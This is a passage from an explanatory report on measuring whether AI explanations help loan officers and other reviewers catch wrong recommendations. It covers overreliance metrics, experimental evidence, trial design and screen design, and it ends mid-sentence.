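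The lender should also decide in advance how it will respond to each kind of failure. If the postcode changes recommendations, the lender has to fix or replace the model, even if the model's explanations disclose this. If an explanation omits a legitimate influence, such as a recent bankruptcy, the lender can keep the recommendation and give officers the result of rerunning the file without the bankruptcy. If the explanations do not help officers predict the model's recommendations, the lender should not present them as the model's reasons, but it can still offer them as arguments for officers to check against the file.

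## Measuring whether a justification helps people judge a decision

To find out whether its model's explanations help its officers, a lender has to give the officers some recommendations that are right and some that are wrong, and record which ones they accept. Tests of faithfulness don't measure this, and many studies have measured something easier.

### Why satisfaction, trust and accuracy mislead

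The easiest method is to ask people what they think of the system. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices who made charts with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5, although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports average trust scores of 3.99 among people who saw full explanations and 3.41 among those who saw few or none. As in the study of imagined court rulings, the scores do not show whether the extra trust was deserved. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that in some studies even incorrect explanations raised trust.

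People may also prefer the explanation that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether meals exceeded a certain percentage of fat. A simulated AI gave advice, some of it wrong, and explained it either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. People caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists.

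In another experiment, the team asked people to predict the AI's answer rather than make the decision themselves. These people trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. The lender should therefore not assume that an explanation that helps officers predict the model's recommendations will also help them decide on loans. People have to study the explanation to predict the model's answer, but a busy officer deciding on a loan can skip it.

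Overall accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, measures performance, but it depends heavily on how often the AI is right. It also doesn't distinguish between an officer accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one.

### Counting errors in each direction

A trial can count these two mistakes separately if the researchers know which recommendations are wrong:

- Overreliance is the number of wrong recommendations that people accept, divided by the number of wrong recommendations.
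- Underreliance is the number of right recommendations that people reject, divided by the number of right recommendations.
- False trust is the number of wrong recommendations that people accept, divided by all the recommendations they accept.

Suppose officers review 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. The table shows what might happen when they see only the recommendation, when they also see a persuasive justification, and when they accept every recommendation.

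| Officers | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the recommendation only | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 85% | 60% | 10% | 6.9% |
| Also see a justification | 88 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 89% | 90% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Accept everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The justification raises accuracy by four points, but the officers miss nine of the ten errors instead of six. The officers who accept everything have the highest accuracy and catch no errors.

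An officer can use false trust to estimate how often an accepted recommendation will be wrong, but it also changes with the AI's error rate. If 50 of 100 recommendations were wrong and the officers who see only the recommendation behaved as before, they would accept 45 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Their overreliance would still be 60%, but their false trust would rise from 6.9% to 40%. Researchers therefore cannot compare false trust between trials with different error rates.

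The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight exam problems that were mostly too hard for them, each with a language model's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Another group also saw an argument that each answer was correct, and accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Overreliance was therefore higher with the argument, but false trust was lower, at 43.9% compared with 47.3%, because the argument increased acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones. Palod and colleagues write that such explanations increase false trust, although their own formula gives a decrease here.

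Each group had about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a four-point difference in overreliance could easily be chance. Still, the explanation people most often rated helpful, the one-sided argument (83% of the time), also had the highest overreliance.

Someone who accepts a recommendation may not be relying on it, since they might have reached the same decision alone. Many researchers therefore record a person's decision before and after the advice, as 20 of 22 studies did in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). Researchers can then count how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right, and how often they kept their decision when they were right and the AI was wrong. Someone who does each in most of the relevant cases is using the advice well.

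Measures of overreliance and underreliance are still far from standard. Raees and Papangelis included only studies with some objective measure of appropriate reliance, and even among these, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance, while 16 reported final accuracy.

### A balanced measure of verifiability

A justification ought to make wrong answers look worse and right answers look better. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability and propose a measure for it. A reader first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing a justification. The same reader or another one then judges it with the justification. The first judgement and the truth together sort the answers into four cells:

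- True positives (TP) are right answers that the reader accepted without a justification.
- False negatives (FN) are right answers that the reader rejected.
- False positives (FP) are wrong answers that the reader accepted.
- True negatives (TN) are wrong answers that the reader rejected.

For each cell, v is the share of answers that readers judge correctly once they have the justification. The balanced score is the plain average of the four:

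v_bal = ¼ [v(TP) + v(FN) + v(FP) + v(TN)]

It gives wrong answers, however rare, as much weight as right ones. We can see why that matters by returning to the 100 loan recommendations. We sort them by the judgements of the officers who saw only the recommendation, and then a reader who accepts everything judges them with the justification.

| Cell | Recommendations | Judged correctly by a reader who accepts everything | v |
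|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 81 | 81 | 1 |
| FN | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| FP | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| TN | 4 | 0 | 0 |

This reader's accuracy is 90%, but the balanced score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Someone who rejected every answer or tossed a coin would also score 0.5 on average. A score of 1 means that readers with the justification judged every answer correctly.

A score above 0.5 does not prove that the justification helped. If the second group of readers ignores the justification and judges each answer correctly 80% of the time, whichever cell it is in, their score is 0.80 even though the justification contributed nothing. But a reader who makes both judgements and never changes their mind scores exactly 0.5, however accurate they are, because v is 1 in two cells and 0 in the other two. The measure is therefore most informative for comparing different justifications of the same answers, with the same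 readers.

### Better models and more convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues first tested whether justifications help people judge answers. They recruited 19 university students who had passed a screening test, and chose 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference, about four judgements out of roughly 150, is too small to show that the justifications did harm. A large benefit would probably have been visible, and there was no sign of one. The students could often check the answers themselves, so the justifications may have added little.

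For the larger experiments, language models replaced the students as readers. The team compared seven models on five sets of questions and found that more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability. On school arithmetic, Llama3.1-8B, a small model, answered 77.9% of questions correctly and had a verifiability of 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9% correctly and had a verifiability of 0.569. With DeepSeek's justifications, readers caught only 7% of the wrong answers that had passed the check without a justification. They also caught only 26% of those that had failed it, so they now accepted most of the errors that the check had detected.

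Llama4-Maverick was one exception. It was right on 90.3% of the competition problems and had the highest verifiability of the seven models on them, at 0.833. The comparison is also not quite fair to strong models. They get easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle, and they make so few mistakes that half of the score can depend on a handful of answers. The readers were also small, cheap models, which may have been less able than the models they were judging. The result is still worrying for a lender, because as its model improves, its officers will face fewer errors but be less likely to notice each one.

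Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence on training. They followed two models through successive stages, including preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better. They suggest that preference optimisation makes every answer more fluent and so removes cues that something is wrong. They report results on four sets of questions for each model, which gives eight comparisons. After preference optimisation, readers caught a smaller share of the wrong answers in the true-negative cell in all eight comparisons, and a smaller share of those in the false-positive cell in six. For one model on school arithmetic, the share caught in the false-positive cell fell from 0.717 to 0.602.

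The balanced score still rose in six of the eight comparisons, because readers recognised more of the right answers they had previously rejected. Even a balanced score can therefore rise when readers detect fewer errors, so a lender should look at all four cells.

Rewriting the justifications did little to help. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, a more formal style and simpler language, without changing the content. On school arithmetic, all three lowered the score for every model tested, by up to 0.080. Elsewhere the effects were small and mixed. Adding hedges when the model's internal confidence was low did not help much either, because that confidence often isn't low when the answer is wrong. Hedging every answer worked about as well as hedging only the low-confidence ones.

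Adding information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083. Comparing answers did not work consistently for factual questions, so for those the team had a stronger model check each claim and marked the false or unverifiable ones in the text. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. A loan officer will probably gain more from a note that the payslips contradict the stated employment date than from a clearer account of why short employment matters.

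### Language models as stand-in readers

Researchers can test thousands of justifications at little cost by using models as readers, but the results depend on how the models read. Zhu and colleagues compared three models with their students using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

| Readers | Accuracy without a justification | Accuracy with a justification |
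|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models that answer immediately | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models that first write out their thinking | 85.0% | 90.8% |

Justifications improved accuracy by 30 points for the models that answer immediately, but did not improve it for the students. A researcher who used only those models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the students. The models gained so much because they could not solve the problems without writing out intermediate steps, and the justifications supplied those steps. When the answers had no justifications, the models' agreement with the students was only 0.065, but it rose to 0.481 when the models wrote out their thinking first.

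Zhu and colleagues therefore used models that reason before answering for the judgements without justifications, and models that answer immediately for the judgements with them. Agreement on the judgements with justifications was 0.501, which they call high, although values around 0.5 usually count as moderate. Model readers seem good enough to weed out poor justifications before a trial, but they cannot replace the officers in it, particularly when an officer knows something about local employers or recognises a forged payslip.

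### The average effect of explanations

People who get AI advice with an explanation usually do better than people who get no help, but the advice alone may account for that. Measuring what the explanation adds requires comparing them with people who get only the advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) makes the two comparisons separately. It is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 33 studies in which people had to choose between categories, and it gives effects in standard deviations.

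| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, compared with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, compared with AI output alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, AI with explanations would raise their accuracy by about five points, about one of which would come from the explanations.

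Even that one point is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Excluding the high-risk studies reduced the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval that included zero.

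*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. In 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, the combinations did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

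The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to collect and combine experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and showed the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time the gains over people alone were larger where the AI gave explanations. But the experiments with and without explanations also differed in other ways, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory. Haag's comparison is better evidence on the effect of explanations, because its control groups received the AI's output without an explanation.

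### Why an average near zero can hide large effects

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether or not it is correct. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The explanations did not improve the combined performance of the participants and the AI.

The arithmetic is simple for a yes-or-no decision. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, r the rise in acceptance of right ones, and w the rise in acceptance of wrong ones. Then

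change in accuracy = p × r − (1 − p) × w

Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether the advice is correct or incorrect. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 8 points. If it is right half the time, their accuracy stays the same, and if it is right 30% of the time, their accuracy falls by 4 points. The explanation doesn't help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice in any of these cases, but a trial with a very accurate AI will make it look useful.

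Averages across tasks also combine gains with losses. In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
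|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, loan officers who predict repayment less accurately than the lender's network will probably lower accuracy when they overrule it based on the same facts. Officers are more likely to improve on the network's decision when they have evidence it lacks, such as the new doctor's hospital contract. A trial should therefore include such cases and report them separately.

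### Running a trial with loan officers

The lender first needs cases where it knows the correct decision. It can create them by taking files that experienced staff have checked thoroughly and planting errors in some of them, such as a debt that belongs to a namesake, an employment date that the payslips contradict, or a refusal that breaks the lending policy. A few files should also contain a correct recommendation with a bad justification, such as one that relies on the postcode, because an officer should object to the reason even if the decision stands. Repayment records alone are not enough to identify correct decisions, because they leave out the people the lender refused, and an approval can be reasonable even if the borrower later defaults.

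The number of planted errors is a compromise. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong because a nearly perfect model makes too few errors to study. But *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people use an AI less after seeing it make more errors. Officers who see an error in every second file will become suspicious, so the trial may underestimate how often they would miss errors at work.

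A realistic error rate requires far more reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, each group must judge about 385 wrong recommendations. That takes 770 reviews per group if half the recommendations are wrong and 7,700 if 5% are. The actual numbers are higher, because judgements by the same officer tend to be similar. The lender could use a high error rate to choose between justifications, then test the chosen one at the normal rate during ordinary work. Officers should all see the errors at the same positions in the sequence, as Buçinca's participants did, because an early error can affect how they treat later recommendations.

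The participants should be the people who will do the job. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and 7 studies used a simulated AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowd workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did, so their results may not carry over to loan officers. Officers should have their usual documents, time limits and workload. If they normally have four minutes per file, a trial that allows twenty will show only how much a justification helps people who have time to check it.

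The lender should assign officers at random to one of three groups and run the AI by itself on the same files:

| Condition | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | Whether the AI helps at all |
| Officer with the recommendation | How much of the help comes from the recommendation itself |
| Officer with the recommendation and justification | What the justification adds |
| AI alone | Whether the officer improves on the AI |

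Researchers often don't measure the AI alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in *AutoAnalysis* did. If the lender can afford another group of officers, it could give them a general description of how the model works in place of the justification. If they accept as many recommendations as the officers who see the justification, its content probably has little to do with its effect.

Asking officers to decide before they see the recommendation gives more detailed data, but it may change how they treat the advice. If officers will see the recommendation first in practice, the trial should use that order and take the unaided decisions from the officers who work alone. Feedback on whether past decisions were right can also change how much officers rely on the advice, so every group should get the same amount of feedback.

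Haag's ratings suggest that the lender should also publish or at least record its plan of analysis before the trial, check that the groups were similar at the start, and avoid dropping participants afterwards. The plan should name overreliance and underreliance as separate outcomes, each split between refusals and approvals. An officer who accepts a wrong refusal harms an applicant, while one who accepts a wrong approval may cost the lender money and leave the borrower with a debt they can't repay.

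## Choosing what to show the person who decides

A lender that can measure its officers' mistakes still has to decide what to put on their screens. It could show attributions, a confidence score, the model's reasoning, passages from the applicant's documents, or arguments for and against refusal. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple way to choose, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader check whether the recommendation is right.

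### Explanations that a reader can check

If an AI states only that a maze has a path to the exit, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This is much quicker than solving the maze, so people can accept the good answers and spend their time on the rest. The person and the AI together can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

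People can confirm that a maze has an exit by following the path the AI draws, but if that path crosses a wall, the maze may still have an exit. What the AI has to draw also depends on the question. Fok and Weld expect that people deciding which of three exits is nearest would need the shortest path to each.

Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one on lending, the pair did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only a recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, after the results were public.

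A loan decision is harder to check than a maze solution, because nobody can know today whether an applicant will repay. But the lender can make it possible for the loan officer to check whether the debt belongs to the applicant, when their job began, and whether the refusal follows the lending policy.

### Attributions and confidence scores

An attribution of −0.225 for short employment does not show whether the employment record is accurate. Attributions can expose faults such as the use of a postcode, but Fok and Weld point out that a wrong recommendation often has plausible reasons and a right one can have bad reasons.

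Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide on eight loan requests each. They compared no AI, an AI prediction alone, and a prediction with one of four kinds of explanation: similar cases, the contribution of each fact, a rule, or a counterfactual. Showing the contribution of each fact did not make people more accurate than the other displays did. Counterfactuals raised overall accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, people who saw counterfactuals followed it more often and with less effort. This result does not show that counterfactuals help an officer notice a wrong refusal.

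People in this experiment also followed the AI more when it displayed high confidence. A confidence score helps only if it is informative when the officer needs it, which is mainly when the officer and the AI disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreements in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two of the systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When the team and the AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's confidence was little better than chance. On one question, one system was 93% confident in "carbon" while another was 87% confident in the correct answer, "nitrogen".

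Language models can also express confidence in words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read explanations from older models, such as GPT-3.5, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, people who had read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right one a higher estimate only 59% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

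Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers selected the cases where this wording matched the internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most people lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A loan officer, unlike these people, can ask the applicant for another document, so the lender should present low confidence as a reason to investigate rather than to overrule the model.

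### Reasoning text and arguments on both sides

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues compared five displays, including the two already described, with 25 people in each group.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
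| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people shown arguments for and against an answer had the lowest false trust, but people shown the raw reasoning were equally accurate. People who saw a summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 percentage points, or about seven judgements in a group of roughly 100, and chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 points. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

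The choice between raw reasoning and two-sided arguments also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Readers of the raw reasoning would then judge correctly 72% of the time, and readers of the two-sided arguments 66%. But readers of the two-sided arguments would catch 53% of the AI's errors, compared with 46% for readers of the raw reasoning. A lender that considers a wrong refusal much worse than an unnecessary second look could reasonably prefer the two-sided arguments, even though readers would judge correctly less often overall.

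Raw reasoning can contain signs that an answer is wrong. When people rated the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. Confused reasoning may therefore be a useful warning, which a lender could remove by tidying up the reasoning.

Two-sided arguments can be uninformative because a language model can write a competent case against almost any refusal. An officer who sees one every time learns little about which refusals are wrong. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they already knew the answer, it was 61.5% with the arguments and 80.0% without them. These subgroups are small, but an unnecessary objection could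 plausibly make a knowledgeable officer doubt a correct judgement.

### When a model's explanation helps people catch errors

An experiment with logic questions from the American law-school admission test had a much better result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each, along with answers from an AI that was right on six. The last column below shows how often people rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

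| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation written by the model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Only the group that saw the model's explanations was more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%. That group corrected 38 of the AI's 80 wrong answers, still less than half, while the group that saw only the answer corrected 22 of 80. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrections, which looks like a copying error, so the corrections result is less certain than the accuracy result.

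The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles in which people chose the missing panel of a pattern. Among 100 people, accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. People who saw the model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. In a separate test, 27 people saw the AI's answer and then the explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer. The explanation made them more confident but left their accuracy about the same.

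The tasks differ in how easily people can check an explanation. A law-school question states all its premises in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to match a written explanation to shapes. A heatmap shows which areas affected the answer, but not the rule behind the pattern. Palod's participants could read every step, but most of the science was too advanced for them. An explanation seems to help when readers have both the evidence and the skill to check it.

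This account doesn't explain all the results. The experts' explanations concerned the same law-school questions as the model's but helped much less. Cohen and colleagues took them from the study by Bansal's team, whose explanations Fok and Weld had classified as not letting people check the answer. Whether people can check an answer may therefore depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the task, which would make Fok and Weld's principle harder to apply in advance. The law-school and puzzle experiments also used different models, which could account for part of the difference.

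A loan refusal is like a law-school question if it follows from a written policy and documents the officer can read, but more like one of Palod's exam problems if it depends on a statistical pattern in thousands of past loans.

### Passages, sources and contradictions

An officer checking a stated fact could read the whole document, a few relevant passages or a model's account of it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options with 162 people, who judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the facts were wrong. The figures for accepted errors below are estimates calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates.

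| Shown with the extracted fact | Time per fact | Accuracy | Facts accepted | Wrong facts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three retrieved passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but people who read the model's explanations missed far more errors. The setup probably exaggerated this effect, because Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. A lender would mislead people in the same way if it labelled a one-sided justification as a second opinion.

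Passages worked well for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For answers that combined several parts of an article, people were more accurate with the full text than with the model's explanation, and the full text also seemed to help somewhat more than the passages. A payslip excerpt may therefore be enough to confirm an employment date, but an officer who needs to know whether someone's income is stable should have all the bank statements.

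Sources can also help people judge a chatbot's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people right and wrong answers to difficult factual questions. People who saw only the answer accepted 67% of right answers and 78% of wrong ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding links to sources changed these figures to 73% and 68%, an improvement on both. Adding an explanation without links raised both, to 78% and 83%. With both an explanation and links, people accepted 80% of right answers and 77% of wrong ones, so the explanation removed most of the links' benefit for catching errors.

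The links led to real and mostly accurate pages. A lender could not assume this of links written by a model. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a link. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) instead put two documents in the same window as an AI's verdict on a claim. Only three of 208 people never opened a document, and 64% opened both for every claim. Participants accepted 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment does not show how much the documents helped. Caution was also easy, because the alternative to accepting a verdict was to "do more research". Still, the lender has good reason to display the payslip on screen instead of linking to it.

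Some explanations contradict themselves. In Kim's experiment, the explanation for one wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at only about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three explanations had contradictions, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the difference. A lender could use software to check for contradictions between the stated reasons and the file, but officers might then assume that a file without a warning is correct.

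Quotations can also persuade people who do not check them. In the quiz tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But Gor and colleagues found that people trusted explanations with quotations, even though it was other features, such as coherent reasoning, that predicted a right answer.

Too much evidence can make a screen hard to use. *PaperTrail*, a tool by Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), splits a model's answer into separate claims, matches each with evidence from research papers, and marks unsupported claims and omissions. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited model-written drafts using this tool and an ordinary interface that linked to sources. The tool lowered their trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of the draft and found the tool harder to use.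 The study counted changed words rather than corrected mistakes, so the researchers may have made better edits without making more of them. The result gives a lender a reason to show evidence only for the few facts that could reverse a decision, instead of for all 20.

### Two screens for one refusal

Suppose the refused applicant's file contains the error described earlier, in which a change in the employer's name made a job of six years look two months old. The lender could present the refusal in either of these ways:

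| Part of the screen | Screen that persuades | Screen that can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Refuse. Confidence: 80%." | "Refuse. Estimated chance of repayment: 0.20. Approval requires more than 0.50." |
| Reasons | "Heavy debt and an unsettled work history are strong signs of financial strain. Refusal is the prudent choice." A chart shows −0.275 for debt and −0.225 for employment. | "High debt and short employment together. Without high debt, the score would be 0.60. Without short employment, it would be 0.55." |
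| Debt | "High" | The entry from the credit report, with the borrower's name, date of birth and the date of the report |
| Employment | "Short" | "Two months", next to the latest payslip and the oldest one on file |
| Evidence against refusal | None | "Payslips under two employer names have the same staff number. This may be one job of six years." |
| Missing information | None | "The score does not take account of the type of contract or recent qualifications." |
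| Full documents | In a separate system | One click away, in the same window |

The persuasive screen could be entirely faithful to the network, which did respond to high debt and short employment. But it gives an officer no reason to doubt the employment date. Officers would probably like it, since people in Palod's experiment most often rated the one-sided argument helpful. Kim's participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 when an explained answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so good ratings would not show that the screen was helping officers judge the decision.

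Some evidence supports each part of the checkable screen, but its strength varies. Putting the payslips next to the stated fact has the strongest support. In Irons's experiment, passages led to far fewer missed errors than the model's explanations did, and nearly everyone in Warren's experiment opened documents in the same window. Kim's results on contradictions support pointing out the matching staff numbers. So do earlier results from Zhu's team, whose model readers judged answers better when the justification marked false claims or disagreements.

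Support for including evidence against refusal is weaker, because the benefit of two-sided arguments in Palod's experiment may be due to chance. The screen therefore shows one specific objection that the officer can confirm from the payslips, and should leave that line empty if there is none. The alternative scores have some support from Cau and Spano's loan experiment, although the benefit they describe came when the AI was right. The scores also show the officer that an error in either fact would reverse the decision, and so which documents to check closely, but the experiment did not test this use.

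The checkable screen omits the attribution chart because the chart would not help the officer verify either fact. It also omits the "80% confidence", which only restates the 0.20 and makes a forecast about the applicant look like a measure of the system's reliability. A separate reliability estimate could be worth adding if the lender had tested it on cases where officers disagreed with the network. The text is short because, in Steyvers's experiment, longer explanations raised confidence without improving judgement.

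If the payslips confirm that the job is two months old, the officer still has a forecast that no document can verify. The screen could then show how many past borrowers with both adverse facts repaid, with a warning that the figure leaves out applicants the lender refused.

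## Arranging when and how people review AI decisions

An officer can have the payslips on the screen and still confirm the refusal without reading them. This is an example of automation bias, which *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines as relying too much on automated advice, even when more accurate information contradicts it. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice without checking it, as this officer did. It also leads to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system gave no warning, such as when an officer overlooks a forged payslip that the software did not flag.

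Experienced professionals make these errors too. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that automation bias is partly a choice, because people check advice when the benefit seems worth the effort. Researchers have usually blamed it on too much trust or too little attention. The team tested their idea with maze puzzles and a simulated AI. On harder puzzles, people used the explanations more, and those who had them overrelied less than those who saw only the AI's answer.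 Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when a correct answer earned a bonus. People also gave up some pay to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to follow.

A simplified version of the idea is that an officer will check a recommendation if

q × s × L > c

Here q is the officer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, s is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the time the officer would lose by missing it, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose the officer thinks 5% of recommendations are wrong, expects a check to catch 60% of errors, and would lose 100 minutes dealing with a missed one. A check is then worth 3 minutes of the officer's time. If the lender improves its network so that only 1% of recommendations are wrong, the same check is worth 36 seconds. This fits earlier research, cited by Romeo and Conti,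 in which people trusted accurate systems more and questioned them less.

L is the officer's loss, and the applicant's may be far larger. An applicant who is wrongly refused may lose a home, but the officer will probably never hear of it unless the applicant complains. Skipping the check can therefore make sense for the officer even when it is bad for the applicant. The lender can lower c by displaying the payslips next to the stated employment date. It can also raise L by crediting officers for the errors they find and not judging them only on how many files they finish.

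### Advice before or after the officer's own judgement

A lender could also make officers think before they can accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who had to choose ingredient swaps that would make meals lower in carbohydrates:

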